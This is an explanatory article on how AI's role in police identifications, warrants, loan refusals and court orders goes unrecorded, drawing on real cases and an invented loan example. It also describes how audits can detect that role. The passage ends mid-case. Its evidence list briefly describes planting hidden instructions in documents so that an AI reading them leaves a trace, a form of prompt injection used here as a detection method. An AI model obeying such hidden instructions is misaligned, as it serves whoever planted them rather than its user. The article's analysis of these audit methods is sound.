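# Concealed AI involvement in consequential decisions and how audits can detect it

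## What it means to conceal AI's part in a decision

Police officers, judges, employers, lenders and benefits offices now use artificial intelligence (AI) when making decisions about people. A face-matching program may supply a suspect's name, a scoring model may rank job applicants, and a language model (a program that generates text, such as ChatGPT) may write a borrower's rejection letter. The paperwork often mentions only the work people did. AI involvement is concealed when AI output influenced a decision but the official record omits this or attributes the AI's work to a person, whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

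The definition leaves out intent because a misleading letter deprives an applicant of the same information whether a manager lied or a clerk didn't know what software the bank had bought. Intent still matters when assigning blame, so deliberate concealment should be distinguished from concealment that happens honestly.

A consequential decision is one that materially affects a person's liberty, livelihood, money or legal rights, such as an arrest, a court order, a hiring choice or a loan refusal. Legislators tend to define the term more narrowly. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies it to decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services, but does not list arrests or court orders. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending challenge by the company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's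 *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

The official record is the document that states who made a decision and why, such as a police report, a warrant affidavit (the sworn statement behind a search or arrest), a judgment, a rejection letter or a credit notice. Its most obvious use is in an appeal, where the person affected has to challenge the stated reasons. If software wrote those reasons, that person may end up trying to disprove what GovInsider's *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record* calls "an account they did not create".

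Judges also need the record, because courts in the United States must set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious", and they look at the reasons an agency gave to judge whether it reasoned properly. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) compares AI-assisted decisions with the older problem of pretext, where the stated reason differs from the actual one. Asking the model to explain its output does not establish the actual reason, since the explanation may not match how the model produced that output.

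The record also assigns responsibility by naming someone who can answer questions and correct mistakes. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) uses the term "unowned judgment" for an evaluation or decision that AI has shaped and that no accountable person or institution is prepared to stand behind. An agency also needs the record to find the cases in which staff used its software, so that it can measure how often the software errs. If the files never mention the software, nobody can count its errors, and the same mistake can recur for years.

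### What the AI contributes

AI can supply a lead or a fact. A face-recognition search returns candidate names, an enhancement program makes a blurred number plate readable, and document software takes an income figure off a payslip. People may do all the work after that, so the AI's step is easy to leave out of the account. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* applies the policing term "parallel construction" to this omission. In parallel construction, the official account begins after investigators have already obtained the critical lead elsewhere.

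AI can score or rank people, and its output then directly affects the outcome. The organisation that computes the score may not be the one that issues the refusal. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. The judges relied on the referring court's description of how lenders treat such scores in practice (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

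AI can also draft the reasons for a decision. This counts as AI involvement even where a person had already settled the outcome, because the reasons are part of the decision for anyone who has to appeal. Colorado's law does not cover a tool that an individual uses solely to summarise, organise, translate or draft information for human review. That exclusion is sensible for tidying prose, but harder to defend where the tool comes up with reasons that the signer had not thought of. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* describes something similar in the US Social Security Administration's claims software, which generates the explanation that courts later read. A line of reasoning that the software makes hard to reach is unlikely to get into that explanation.

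The same AI program can play a trivial part in one case and a large part in another. Ye gives the example of peer review, in which researchers assess each other's papers. One reviewer uses AI to polish the wording of a judgment she formed alone, while another submits AI-generated objections that he could not defend if the author replied.

### How its part drops out of the record

Deliberate denial is the clearest form of concealment. Someone who knows that AI contributed to a decision says that it did not, or signs a document to that effect. Proving this requires evidence of what that person knew, which case files rarely contain.

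Euphemisms can obscure AI's part in a decision while still leaving some trace of it. For example, a police report credits "investigative means", or a company describes its process as "decision support" with a "human in the loop". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that "human in the loop" reassures people about oversight without telling them what the human does. They suggest asking what effect the person has on the decisions and whether anyone has evidence of it.

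Omission can also conceal AI's part in a decision when no rule requires anyone to disclose it. If a form has no box for AI use, the form will not record it, and the official who fills it in has not broken any rule.

Finally, AI's part can be concealed because the signer does not know that a subordinate or a supplier used it. Subordinates can have good reason to keep quiet. Ye cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists were reluctant to discuss their AI use with colleagues who might think it lazy. Suppliers' commercial licences commonly prevent the agency that buys a tool from seeing its design and training data, as The Regulatory Review notes. Under Colorado's law, a company that refuses somebody must have a process for telling them the system's name, version and developer, but only to the extent that the developer passed the information on.

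An organisation can also know that it uses a tool but be wrong about what the tool does. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, reported in *Meaningful human involvement* that most employers it dealt with believed their recruitment software only supported decisions, but the evidence it saw indicated that the software was making them. The finding is based on voluntary conversations with over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, which ICO's *Recruitment rewired* describes as engagement, not an audit. It is fair evidence that employers make this mistake easily, but it only weakly indicates how many do.

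### Signing, using and relying

Those employers pointed to the managers who clicked the button. Such approval can be nominal sign-off, in which a person formally approves a decision without examining it enough to change it. The ICO gives the example of a recruiting manager who sees every candidate's answers along with a red, amber or green score. The manager studies the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red rejections solely automated decisions, even though a human made each click, but accepts that a green candidate in the same batch has had a real human assessment. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) similarly treats a person who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judging, as part of the process rather than as an overseer.

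It is hard to tell from outside whether an official reviewed an AI's recommendation or merely approved it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes monitoring how fast officials approve recommendations and how often they override them. Speed seems the better sign, because nobody can check a forty-page file in ten seconds. A low override rate is ambiguous. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) points out that unchanged approvals may reflect a good model or a ceremonial review, and that a recorded review may prove little on its own. One measure it lists avoids the ambiguity by planting known errors among the recommendations and counting how many the reviewer catches. This tests the reviewer's habits but does not establish whether he read a particular file.

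Using AI, relying on it and hiding it are separate facts. Use means running all or part of a case through a system and getting output back, which a log or saved draft can prove. Reliance is how much a person's decision changes when the AI's advice changes. A single case file seldom proves reliance because it can't show what the same official would have decided on different advice, so proof usually has to come from experiments or comparisons across many cases. To prove concealment, an investigator has to establish that AI output had some influence and compare that influence with what the official record says. To accuse someone of lying, the investigator also has to prove that the person knew the record was misleading.

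A judge might ask a chatbot a question, disregard the answer and write the judgment alone. She has used the chatbot without relying on it, so under the definition above she has concealed nothing. A benefits office might state on every letter that software recommended the result, then approve every recommendation unread. It relies almost totally on the software but has hidden nothing about it, though claiming careful human review could conceal that reliance. Finding that a model wrote a passage is therefore not enough to show that anyone relied on the model or concealed its part in a decision. Ye argues that detection reveals little about which parts of the work the writer delegated or whether they could defend them, and even a full trace of where a judgment came from cannot show that the person made it their own.

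### One loan refusal, from application to letter

This case is invented, but the credit rules in it are real US rules. Ms Hale applies online for $14,000 to buy a used car. She uploads bank statements and payslips from her two jobs.

Software from an outside supplier reads the documents, misses the second job and enters Ms Hale's monthly income as $2,900 instead of $3,700. If the bank stores that output next to the payslips, with the software's version number, anyone can find the error later. If the file has only a field headed "verified income", the figure looks as if a clerk checked it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* requires a lender to keep for 25 months the application and any other recorded information used to evaluate it. A lender whose computer decides mechanically, from the entered items alone, may keep just those items. In Ms Hale's case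 that would be the $2,900, with no record of where it came from.

A scoring model places a loan applicant in a grey band between approval and refusal and attaches the words "decline suggested". The bank can save her score, the factors that lowered it, the cut-offs and the model version. But the bank loses this information if the loan officer's screen shows only an amber flag and the supplier keeps the rest.

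The loan officer, Mr Ortiz, opens the file shortly before five o'clock and clicks "decline" forty seconds later. The bank's system could log which documents he opened, for how long, and what he thought before he saw the AI's suggestion, but the file says only "Reviewed by R. Ortiz".

Those forty seconds matter legally. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on refusal notices, requires a lender's reasons to come from whichever stage the applicant failed. If she failed the scoring, the reasons must be factors that the system scored. If she passed it and a person then refused her, they must be factors that this person actually reviewed. In a grey-band case like hers, they must come from both. Mr Ortiz reviewed almost nothing, so the bank can hardly write an accurate letter, and nothing in the file would alert it to the problem.

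He then pastes a line of notes into a chatbot on his own phone and asks for a polite refusal. The draft opens with "After careful review, our lending team" and gives two reasons, insufficient income and short length of employment. The chatbot added the second reason, which neither the scoring model nor Mr Ortiz had considered. He signs the letter. His prompt and the draft would show where the extra reason came from, but they are in a private account that the bank does not know about.

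The padding breaks the CFPB's rule that reasons must accurately describe the "factors actually considered or scored", but leaving out the AI's role does not break the rules. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* it may not tell her only that she missed a qualifying score. Even a scrupulous bank could remove the padding, have someone properly review the file as it stood, and send a letter that gives income as the reason without mentioning the software that misread it. If Ms Hale lived in Colorado and the refusal came after the new law took effect, the notice would also have to describe the scoring system's role in plain language. It would probably still not mention the chatbot, because of the exclusion for drafting tools.

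When she phones to complain, a clerk opens the file and tells her in good faith that a loan officer assessed her application personally. So she argues about her length of employment, and the misread payslip goes uncorrected. The same could happen to a borrower in Europe, despite stronger legal rights. According to the European Parliament's summary, the European Union's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023), whose rules have applied since 20 November 2026, entitles borrowers to human intervention when a credit assessment involves automated processing. But borrowers who believe a human has already made the decision have little reason to request it.

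### Kinds of evidence

Ms Hale could not work any of this out from her letter. Investigators and researchers have more to go on:

- Court filings, police files and regulators' findings can establish that AI's part went unrecorded in a particular matter, though not how often that happens elsewhere.
- Compliance checks show whether organisations publish the notices that disclosure laws require of them.
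- Surveys and experiments on hidden use give an idea of how many people keep quiet about AI, and why.
- Experiments that vary the AI's advice measure reliance.
- An AI-text detector, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a passage, can pick out documents worth a closer look, provided that its false positive rate (the share of human-made items it wrongly flags) is low.
- A planted marker is an instruction hidden in a document that makes an AI reading it leave a recognisable trace in its output, and the trace is evidence that somebody gave the document to an AI.
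- Judgment detection works from scores or decisions alone, without any written reasons, and may reveal that a language model made them.
- A provenance log, made at the time of use, shows which system produced what, from which input, and what a person then changed.

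## Police cases of hidden facial recognition and AI-written reports

Some of the best evidence of concealed AI involvement comes from American police work. An arrest produces reports and sworn statements, which a lawyer or reporter can compare with the software's records if they obtain them. Most of the known cases involve face recognition, but officers have also begun using chatbots to write reports.

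### From a ranked list to a named suspect

A face search begins with a "probe image" of the unknown person, often a still from a security camera. The software converts the face into a numerical template, compares it with templates of the photographs in a database, gives each pair a similarity score and returns the highest-scoring photographs in order. Lawyers for Robert Dillon, a Florida man suing police over his arrest, explain in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that the score measures how close two templates are, so a score of 93% does not mean a 93% chance that the photographs show the same person.

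A facial recognition search will usually rank someone first even if the culprit's picture is not in the database. Police may also set the match threshold low to fill the list of candidates, as the biometrics expert Michael King told the New Jersey Supreme Court in *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026). Large databases make lookalikes more likely. Florida's police system held over 38.5 million images in 2022, according to Dillon's lawyers. If only one picture in a million strongly resembled a given stranger, a search of that system could turn up about 38 lookalikes. Police in Middleburg Heights, an Ohio suburb of 15,000 people, got 284 leads from one search, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology*.

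An officer's written report can leave out much of this. In the Miles case, Jersey City police investigating a fatal shooting ran a facial recognition search on a photograph from Instagram. An officer reported "a positive match" for Tybear Miles. Prosecutors later gave his lawyer two lists of ten results. Miles was eighth on one list, while the other began with five pictures of him, followed by pictures of five other people. The New Jersey State Police had no record of any search in the case, and the public defender's office told the court that it was very unclear where the results had come from.

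A face search can also lead to a witness identification. An officer picks a candidate from the search results and puts his photograph in a line-up with five "fillers", people known to be innocent, whom the officer chooses because they look like the candidate. But the software chose the candidate because he looks like the culprit, so he will probably resemble the culprit more than the fillers do. Dillon's lawyers argue that a witness who picks the candidate has only repeated the software's choice. The police report can truthfully state that a witness identified the suspect, and a reader will take this as independent evidence. The lawyers count 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed incorrect face searches, and say that more than half involved such a line-up.

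### What officers wrote instead

The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (October 2024) is the largest comparison so far of police search records with what defendants and courts were told. Its reporters spent six months requesting records from more than 100 police departments that had publicly acknowledged using facial recognition. More than 40 sent some data, but only 30 also sent incident reports and arrest warrants, which covered more than 1,000 investigations over four years. The departments that supplied records were in 15 states.

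The reporters then searched court records for any mention of the software and contacted the defendants or their lawyers where they could find them. The vast majority of those they reached did not know that police had used it. Because this method starts from the departments' own records of searches, the reporters did not have to guess from the wording of a report whether software was involved.

Officers often wrote that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means", or credited a witness or another officer. Police in Evansville, Indiana, attributed one identification to a man's tattooed arms, long hair and earlier booking photographs. In Pflugerville, Texas, police investigating a $12,500 shop theft said they had learned a suspect's name "by utilization of investigative databases". That is true in a sense, since a face search does use a database, but the phrase would not prompt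 a defence lawyer to ask about error rates.

The police department in Coral Springs, Florida, had a policy of leaving facial recognition searches out of its reports. Every search result carried the message "Please do not document this investigative lead." The department's deputy chief said that Florida's public disclosure laws exempt investigative techniques, and that police would reveal the source if someone asked in a criminal proceeding. But a defendant who has read only the police report, which doesn't mention the search, has little reason to ask.

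Miami's police had kept detailed logs since 2020, which let the reporters calculate how often people who were arrested learned about the technology. Officers had run 2,500 searches, in cases that led to at least 186 arrests and over 50 convictions. Only 1 in 16 of the people arrested, or roughly a dozen, had learned about it. The department objected that some searches had served other purposes, such as finding a known suspect's social media accounts, but it did not say how many. The disclosure rate for identifications could therefore be higher, but it would still be low unless a large share of the searches had served those other purposes.

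Katherine Fernandez Rundle, the state attorney for Miami-Dade, said that in the vast majority of cases the police had never told her office about the searches either, so prosecutors could not pass the information on. Miami's police and prosecutors promised clearer disclosure after seeing the findings, but Rundle's office would not commit to reviewing the 186 old cases. Police in Arvada, Colorado, by contrast, produced documents showing that they had disclosed every use since a state law began to require it in 2022, so an ordinary police department is evidently able to record its searches.

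### A search warrant in Cleveland

The murder case against Qeyeon Tolbert depends on one paragraph of a sworn affidavit. On 14 February 2024 a man shot Blake Story twice in the back on a Cleveland street, and paramedics found Story's body in his bathtub the next day. City cameras recorded the shooting. *State v. Tolbert* (Ohio Court of Appeals, 2025) describes the footage, in which an unknown man in a dark tracksuit walks ahead of Story, turns up the driveway of 403 East 152nd Street, then comes back to the street behind Story and shoots. The gunman retreats towards the same building and returns to the scene five to ten minutes later.

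Detectives kept watching the area on live cameras. On 20 February they saw a man with a similar build, hairstyle, clothing and walk leave the area of number 403 and go to a shop. They collected the shop's video and sent stills to the Northeast Ohio Regional Fusion Center, an intelligence office that runs searches for local police.

The centre used Clearview AI, a face-search service with billions of photographs from social media and other websites. Police later testified that the search produced "multiple photos of multiple people", according to the ACLU of Ohio. Tolbert was among them, and the centre's report named him as a lead. Detectives learned that he was on parole at Apartment 1 in the same building. They also compared the shop stills with other pictures of him. The lead detective, Michael Legg, later described this comparison as independent verification.

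Legg applied for a warrant to search the apartment that same day. He wrote in paragraph 20 of his affidavit that police had "received an identification" of the man in the shop video by "utilizing the Fusion center". He did not mention face recognition or Clearview, and he did not attach the disclaimer on the centre's report. Under that disclaimer, investigators were to treat results as leads, verify identifications independently and not use the results as evidence in court or in "any court filing", such as his affidavit.

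A judge signed the warrant within the day. Officers found a 9 mm pistol and a black Adidas tracksuit in the apartment and arrested Tolbert, and a grand jury indicted him on 13 counts. His lawyer, Brian Fallon, told News 5 Cleveland that he saw the disclaimer only when the prosecutor's office handed over the search results.

In January 2025 the trial judge suppressed everything officers had found in the apartment. He likened the Fusion Center to an anonymous informant and said that learning the source itself regarded its information as unreliable would have raised "a red flag". Prosecutors then said they could not win a murder conviction without the evidence (The Record, *Prosecutors say they can’t obtain murder conviction after judge throws out evidence*).

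### When an omission invalidates a warrant

American courts judge misleading affidavits by a test from the 1978 Supreme Court case *Franks v. Delaware*. Courts presume that an affidavit is valid, so to get a hearing, a defendant must make a substantial preliminary showing that the officer included a false statement knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, and that the warrant depended on it. At the hearing, the defendant must prove this on the balance of probabilities. The judge then sets the false material aside and decides whether the rest establishes probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence. If it does not, the judge voids the warrant and excludes the evidence found in the search.

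Leaving a fact out of an affidavit can count as a false statement if the officer meant to mislead the judge or recklessly disregarded the risk of doing so. But the Ohio judges also cited a rule that an omission matters only if including the missing fact would have defeated probable cause. To apply this rule, a court rereads the affidavit with the omitted fact added.

The test works poorly for hidden software. In Ohio, reckless disregard means that the officer seriously doubted what he was swearing to, and a detective who trusts the software doesn't. The defendant also has to know about the software search before he can make a preliminary showing. Tolbert learned of it through the exchange of evidence before trial, but many defendants plead guilty before that exchange.

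Paragraph 20 matters to Tolbert's case even apart from what Legg left out. Without it, the affidavit still describes a gunman running towards 403 East 152nd Street and a similar man going in and out of its front entrance six days later. Those facts cast considerable suspicion on the building, but in the passages that the appeals judges quote from the affidavit's factual account, only paragraph 20 connects him with Apartment 1. Legg explained in a later police report that the front entrance opens directly into that apartment, but a court assessing the warrant would have to judge it by what the issuing judge had read.

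The state's position looks stronger if the court instead keeps the paragraph and adds the disclaimer. The judge would then have read that software had proposed a possible name and that this man was on parole at the address the police were already watching, and many judges would probably sign a warrant on that basis.

Tolbert also argued from *State v. Castagnola*, a 2015 Ohio Supreme Court case in which a detective had inferred that a suspect looked up an address on a computer and had stated the inference as fact. The court held that the judge who issues a warrant must have the chance to test any significant inference. An inference's significance depends on how directly it bears on probable cause and how complex the reasoning behind it is. This rule seems to suit face recognition better than *Franks* does, because the defendant need not show that anyone meant to deceive. The judge did not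 see the scoring method, the cut-off or the person's choice from a list that led from "these faces are similar" to "this is the man".

On 25 September 2025, the appeals court's three judges reversed the suppression because the trial judge had not made the necessary findings. He had not decided whether Legg knowingly or recklessly made a false statement, whether the rest of the affidavit was enough, or how significant the hidden inferences were. The appeals judges sent the case back for him to decide these questions. They did not settle either argument or approve the affidavit.

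The case has since been appealed again, apparently because the trial judge threw the evidence out a second time. The *Ohio v. Tolbert Brief* (2026), which the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) filed in April in support of Tolbert, bears a new appeal number. In June, Hoodline's *Cleveland Cops Go All In on Face Scans* (2026) described the prosecutor's appeal against the suppression order as pending.

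### Reid, Dillon and a disclosure order in Washington

Randal Quran Reid spent six days in jail in 2022 over luxury purses that someone had bought with stolen credit cards in Louisiana, a state Reid said he had never visited. A sheriff's detective had sworn that he was "advised by a credible source" to look at Reid. According to The Washington Post, face recognition software had identified Reid, and he learned this from his lawyer days after his arrest. The phrase "credible source" hid more than "investigative means" would have, since a judge will naturally take it to mean a person. The case ended after the lawyer pointed out that Reid has a mole on his face and the person in the picture did not. Reid has sued the sheriff and the detective.

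Dillon's warrant was different because it disclosed the face search. His lawyers sued in June 2026 with the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) and amended it in July. They say police were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child from a McDonald's, and that a sheriff's sergeant told the investigating officer, Scott O'Connell, that a face search had found "a 93% match on facial features". O'Connell put that sentence in his warrant application. A judge signed the warrant in August 2024, and Dillon spent a night in jail. Prosecutors later dropped the charge.

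The lawsuit accuses O'Connell of hiding other evidence. He allegedly left out that the restaurant's manager knew the suspect as a regular customer, and that licence plate readers in the county had not recorded either vehicle belonging to Dillon, who lives more than 300 miles away. O'Connell allegedly also omitted a phone call in which Dillon denied everything and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. These claims come from the plaintiff and are not findings.

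If they are right, the AI in Dillon's case was misdescribed rather than concealed. The judge knew that software had been used but did not know that 93% was not a probability, how many other candidates the search had returned, or that the department's own rules allowed results to be used only as leads. O'Connell also wrote that the manager had picked out "the same subject" as the face search, as though one confirmed the other. Disclosing the tool's name would not have corrected any of this.

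Clearview AI's role in a Washington, D.C., arrest came out within weeks. Police arrested Marquis Foster on 1 July 2026 over a shooting near Howard University. They had run surveillance footage through Clearview, imported the resulting image into their own mugshot database and found Foster there. They then showed his picture to the victim, who picked him out of a line-up. Foster's lawyer told the court she had never heard of such a procedure. Judge Neal Kravitz set a further hearing for 22 July and ordered prosecutors to give the court and the defence more information about the software, according to Biometric Update's *Judge orders disclosure of Clearview AI role in DC facial recognition arrest*. He did not find that the identification was wrong.

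### Police documents that a chatbot helped to write

Language models can also generate false information. West Midlands Police in England discovered this after one produced a reference to a football match that never took place.

Maccabi Tel Aviv were due to play Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. On 24 October the police briefed the city's Safety Advisory Group on the risks, and the group based its decision to bar Maccabi's supporters on that briefing. The police intelligence referred to an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place. Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, had generated the false reference.

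The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs on the Home Affairs Committee that his force did not use AI and attributed the error to a Google search. In January 2026 he wrote to the committee to correct this, saying he had recently discovered that the false result came from Copilot and that he had believed his earlier answers. Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reported the same month that the force had shown confirmation bias by looking for material to support a ban, overstating the danger from the Israeli fans and understating the danger to them. On that account, the ban cannot be blamed only on Copilot, which supplied one false item to people already inclined to believe it.

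Guildford has since left the force. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates serious complaints against police in England and Wales, announced on 26 August that it was investigating him, three officers and a staff member (IOPC, 2026). It has examined more than 600 pieces of evidence. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The listed allegations against Guildford concern his oversight of the briefing, not his answers to MPs. None of the five has yet faced a disciplinary hearing over this, and the IOPC stressed that its notices may not lead to one.

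If Guildford's account is true, he denied in good faith that AI had been used, because nobody had recorded its use where he would see it. The error surfaced only because anyone can check whether two football clubs have played each other. If Copilot had returned a real match with an exaggerated account of the crowd trouble, the exaggeration might well have stayed in the file.

A use-of-force report is harder to check, because much of it concerns what an officer saw and feared at the time. In a November 2025 opinion on immigration agents' treatment of protesters and journalists in Chicago, US District Judge Sara Ellis noted that body-camera footage showed an agent giving ChatGPT several images and a brief sentence about an encounter, and asking it to compile a narrative for a report. Ellis wrote that the practice further undermined the agents' credibility and might explain why their reports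 did not match what the cameras had recorded.

She did not find that ChatGPT had caused any particular discrepancy, and one agent's conduct is weak evidence of how others behave. Her concern is still understandable, because American courts assess force by what a reasonable officer at the scene would have perceived, and a model working from a sentence and a few pictures has no access to that. It can only produce what such reports usually contain. The agent used a general chatbot, whereas products built for police work, such as Axon's Draft One, at least start from body-camera audio. California's SB 524 and Utah's SB 180 now regulate AI-written reports.

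### "It's not evidence"

Police have a serious argument for leaving face searches out of their reports. Detectives follow up tips, rumours and database searches all the time, and most lead nowhere. The evidence they collect afterwards is what counts in court. The Middleburg Heights police chief told News 5 Cleveland, "It's not evidence, it's not evidentiary. It's just to give us direction." A Pflugerville spokeswoman told The Washington Post that officers do not list every tool and database they use.

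The New Jersey State Association of Chiefs of Police (2025) made the legal version of this argument in its brief for the Miles case. It cited a Supreme Court ruling that the constitution does not require prosecutors to give the defence a "complete and detailed accounting" of all police work, and noted that police may keep an informant's identity secret. It argued that the search of Miles's photograph played only a minor part, because an informant who already knew him by a street name supplied the Instagram account, and his sister and former girlfriend later recognised him on video.

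The defence replies that the search itself may help the accused. A list of candidates contains other people who might have done it, and the way police handled the list may show how carefully they investigated. The New Jersey Public Defender's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Public Defender* (2025) makes both points. Miles could add that nobody had identified him as the gunman. His sister and former girlfriend had recognised him in images taken about ninety minutes before the shooting, when several other men were around.

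New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled unanimously in June 2026 that prosecutors must identify the face-search tools they used and explain how they used them, even if they never mention the search at trial. It refused, for the time being, to make them hand over source code. By then the two sides disagreed mostly about disclosing the software's inner workings. The police chiefs accepted that Miles could ask how detectives had used the search, and the state's attorney general conceded that it was prudent to disclose basic information.

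The police argument is strongest where a search only suggests a name and officers then find independent evidence, such as stolen goods in the suspect's car. It is much weaker where the later evidence is a line-up built around the search result. It fails once an officer uses the result to get a warrant, as Legg did, because the result is then part of the evidence for probable cause. The comparison with informants does little to help the argument, since courts protect informants largely because criminals might hurt them, and that risk doesn't apply to a database.

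In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, let Alain Vizcay Osorio sue a detective who had allegedly relied on a face match alone to arrest him for cheque fraud. Meredith wrote that the constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Judges cannot apply that rule when an affidavit cites "a credible source" rather than a face match.

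Other states need not follow New Jersey. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group that supports wider disclosure, notes that the country has no common standard and that some courts have refused defendants' requests for this information. Even a court victory may come too late. In 2023, a New Jersey appeals court ruled that Francisco Arteaga was entitled to details of his face match, but the New York police, who had run the search, declined to provide them. By the time prosecutors reduced the charges, Arteaga had spent four years in jail awaiting trial. He maintains his innocence but told The Washington Post that he pleaded guilty to get home to his children.

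### How often it happens

These cases show that police have hidden AI's part in arrests and searches, but not how often. Reporters asked only departments that had admitted using face recognition, and most of those sent no case files. Departments that had concealed its role in cases may have been the least willing to answer. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics* reports that, for a follow-up investigation, the Post's reporters identified 75 departments that used the technology, and 40 of them shared arrest records. That response rate was higher, but departments still chose whether to share their records.

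Counts of wrongful arrests don't show how often police hide facial recognition searches. The Post knew of seven such arrests in October 2024 and eight by January 2025, which it thought were "probably a small sample of the problem", as quoted in Newser's *A Growing Problem* (2025). Dillon's lawyers had counted 15 by July 2026. These counts include only people whose innocence came to light and who were told about the software. They leave out anyone who pleaded guilty without hearing of it, as well as hidden searches that found the right person, which may be numerous. In one Ohio assault case, the search results included a photograph of Michael Jordan, but Clearview told the Post that the first two pictures were of a man who later pleaded guilty.

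Measuring how often police hide their use of facial recognition would require a log of searches and the paperwork from every case that followed, which the Post had for Miami. Officials in Cuyahoga County, which includes Cleveland, counted 975 searches in nearly six months on behalf of 158 police agencies, but they refused to name the agencies, so outsiders can't match the searches to warrants. When News 5 Cleveland asked the city's public safety director whether Cleveland used face recognition, he replied, "we're not using it right now", two years after Legg had obtained Tolbert's name from the Fusion Center.

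## Court orders and judgments drafted with AI

Some court orders have contained undisclosed AI work, even though judges themselves decide whether police hid too much from a warrant application. In the best-documented cases, AI tools had produced quotations, precedents and even people that did not exist, and the lawyers involved noticed. Exposing the police cases required search records that reporters and defence lawyers had to fight to obtain.

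### A restraining order in Mississippi

A 2025 Mississippi law, House Bill 1193, restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in the state's public schools and colleges. Teachers, students, parents and organisations sued to stop it in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*. On 20 July 2025, federal district judge Henry Wingate granted a temporary restraining order, which briefly blocks a law while the judge considers blocking it for longer.

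*5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) lists the errors in the judge's order. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and two officials whom nobody had sued in the roles it listed. It claimed, without evidence, that three colleges had already cancelled DEI programmes because of the law. Four phrases it quoted from the bill, including "critical race theory", are not in it. It also cited declarations from four people who appear nowhere in the record.

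Lawyers on both sides spotted the errors, according to the Clarke County Tribune. The state attorney general's office consulted the plaintiffs and asked Wingate on 22 July to correct the order. He agreed the next day in a brief docket entry that ended "NO FURTHER WRITTEN ORDER SHALL FOLLOW". The court removed the original from the docket, the public list of filings in a case, and replaced it with a corrected version also dated 20 July.

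The state then asked Wingate to restore the original order and explain what had happened. He refused on 1 August, calling the mistakes "clerical" and adding that "[n]o further explanation is warranted". The corrected order still cited a nonexistent federal appeals court decision, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*. The news site Mississippi Today had publicly questioned that citation in July.

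Wingate gave an explanation only after Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, sent him nine questions about the order on 6 October. Wingate (2025) answered on 21 October in a letter to the head of the federal courts' administrative office. He said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool that writes answers to questions, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the docket, and that the court had then posted an early draft by mistake, before the usual checks. Wingate wrote that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm information, as opposed to errors in "core legal reasoning". A second clerk now reviews every draft in his chambers, and staff attach a printed copy of each case he cites.

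Grassley had asked about AI use in both versions of the order, but in his letter Wingate described it only in the first, so he did not account for the invented precedent in the second. He also did not say whether he had read the draft before it went out under his name. The mistaken posting of a draft explains why nobody caught the errors in July, but it does not explain why he refused to tell the parties about them in August.

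### The appeal

Wingate then granted a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law while a case proceeds, and the state appealed. At the appeal hearing, one judge asked whether the court could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed Wingate's decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*.

On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, vacated the injunction and ordered the district's chief judge to reassign the case to another judge (No. 25-60496). Judge Jerry Smith called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least". The court rarely reassigns cases, but Smith found that this one met both of its tests for doing so, according to Arrington (2026), *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*.

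AI errors were only part of the reason for the decision to vacate and reassign. Smith also found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent, and wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law, apparently to suit a policy agenda. It is unclear whether the invented material alone would have led to the case being taken from Wingate. One judge joined Smith's opinion in full. The third, Catharina Haynes, joined only its last paragraph, which contains the orders to vacate and reassign.

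The panel did not decide whether the law is constitutional and did not sanction Wingate. Mississippi can enforce the law again in the meantime. Much of the harm from the judge's mistakes therefore falls on the plaintiffs, who had not opposed correcting the record. They have lost their injunction and must argue for another before a new judge. The panel gave that judge ten pages of instructions on how to read the law.

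### ChatGPT in a New Jersey securities case

Shareholders of CorMedix, a drug company, say it misled them about its chances of getting a product approved. On 30 June 2025 Judge Julien Neals refused to dismiss their lawsuit. Three weeks later the company's lawyer, Andrew Lichtman, wrote to him to point out a "series of errors". In three of the cases Neals had cited in the shareholders' favour, the judges had dismissed the claims. Other decisions did not contain the words he had quoted from them, and he had attributed to the company's side two statements that nobody had accused it of making.

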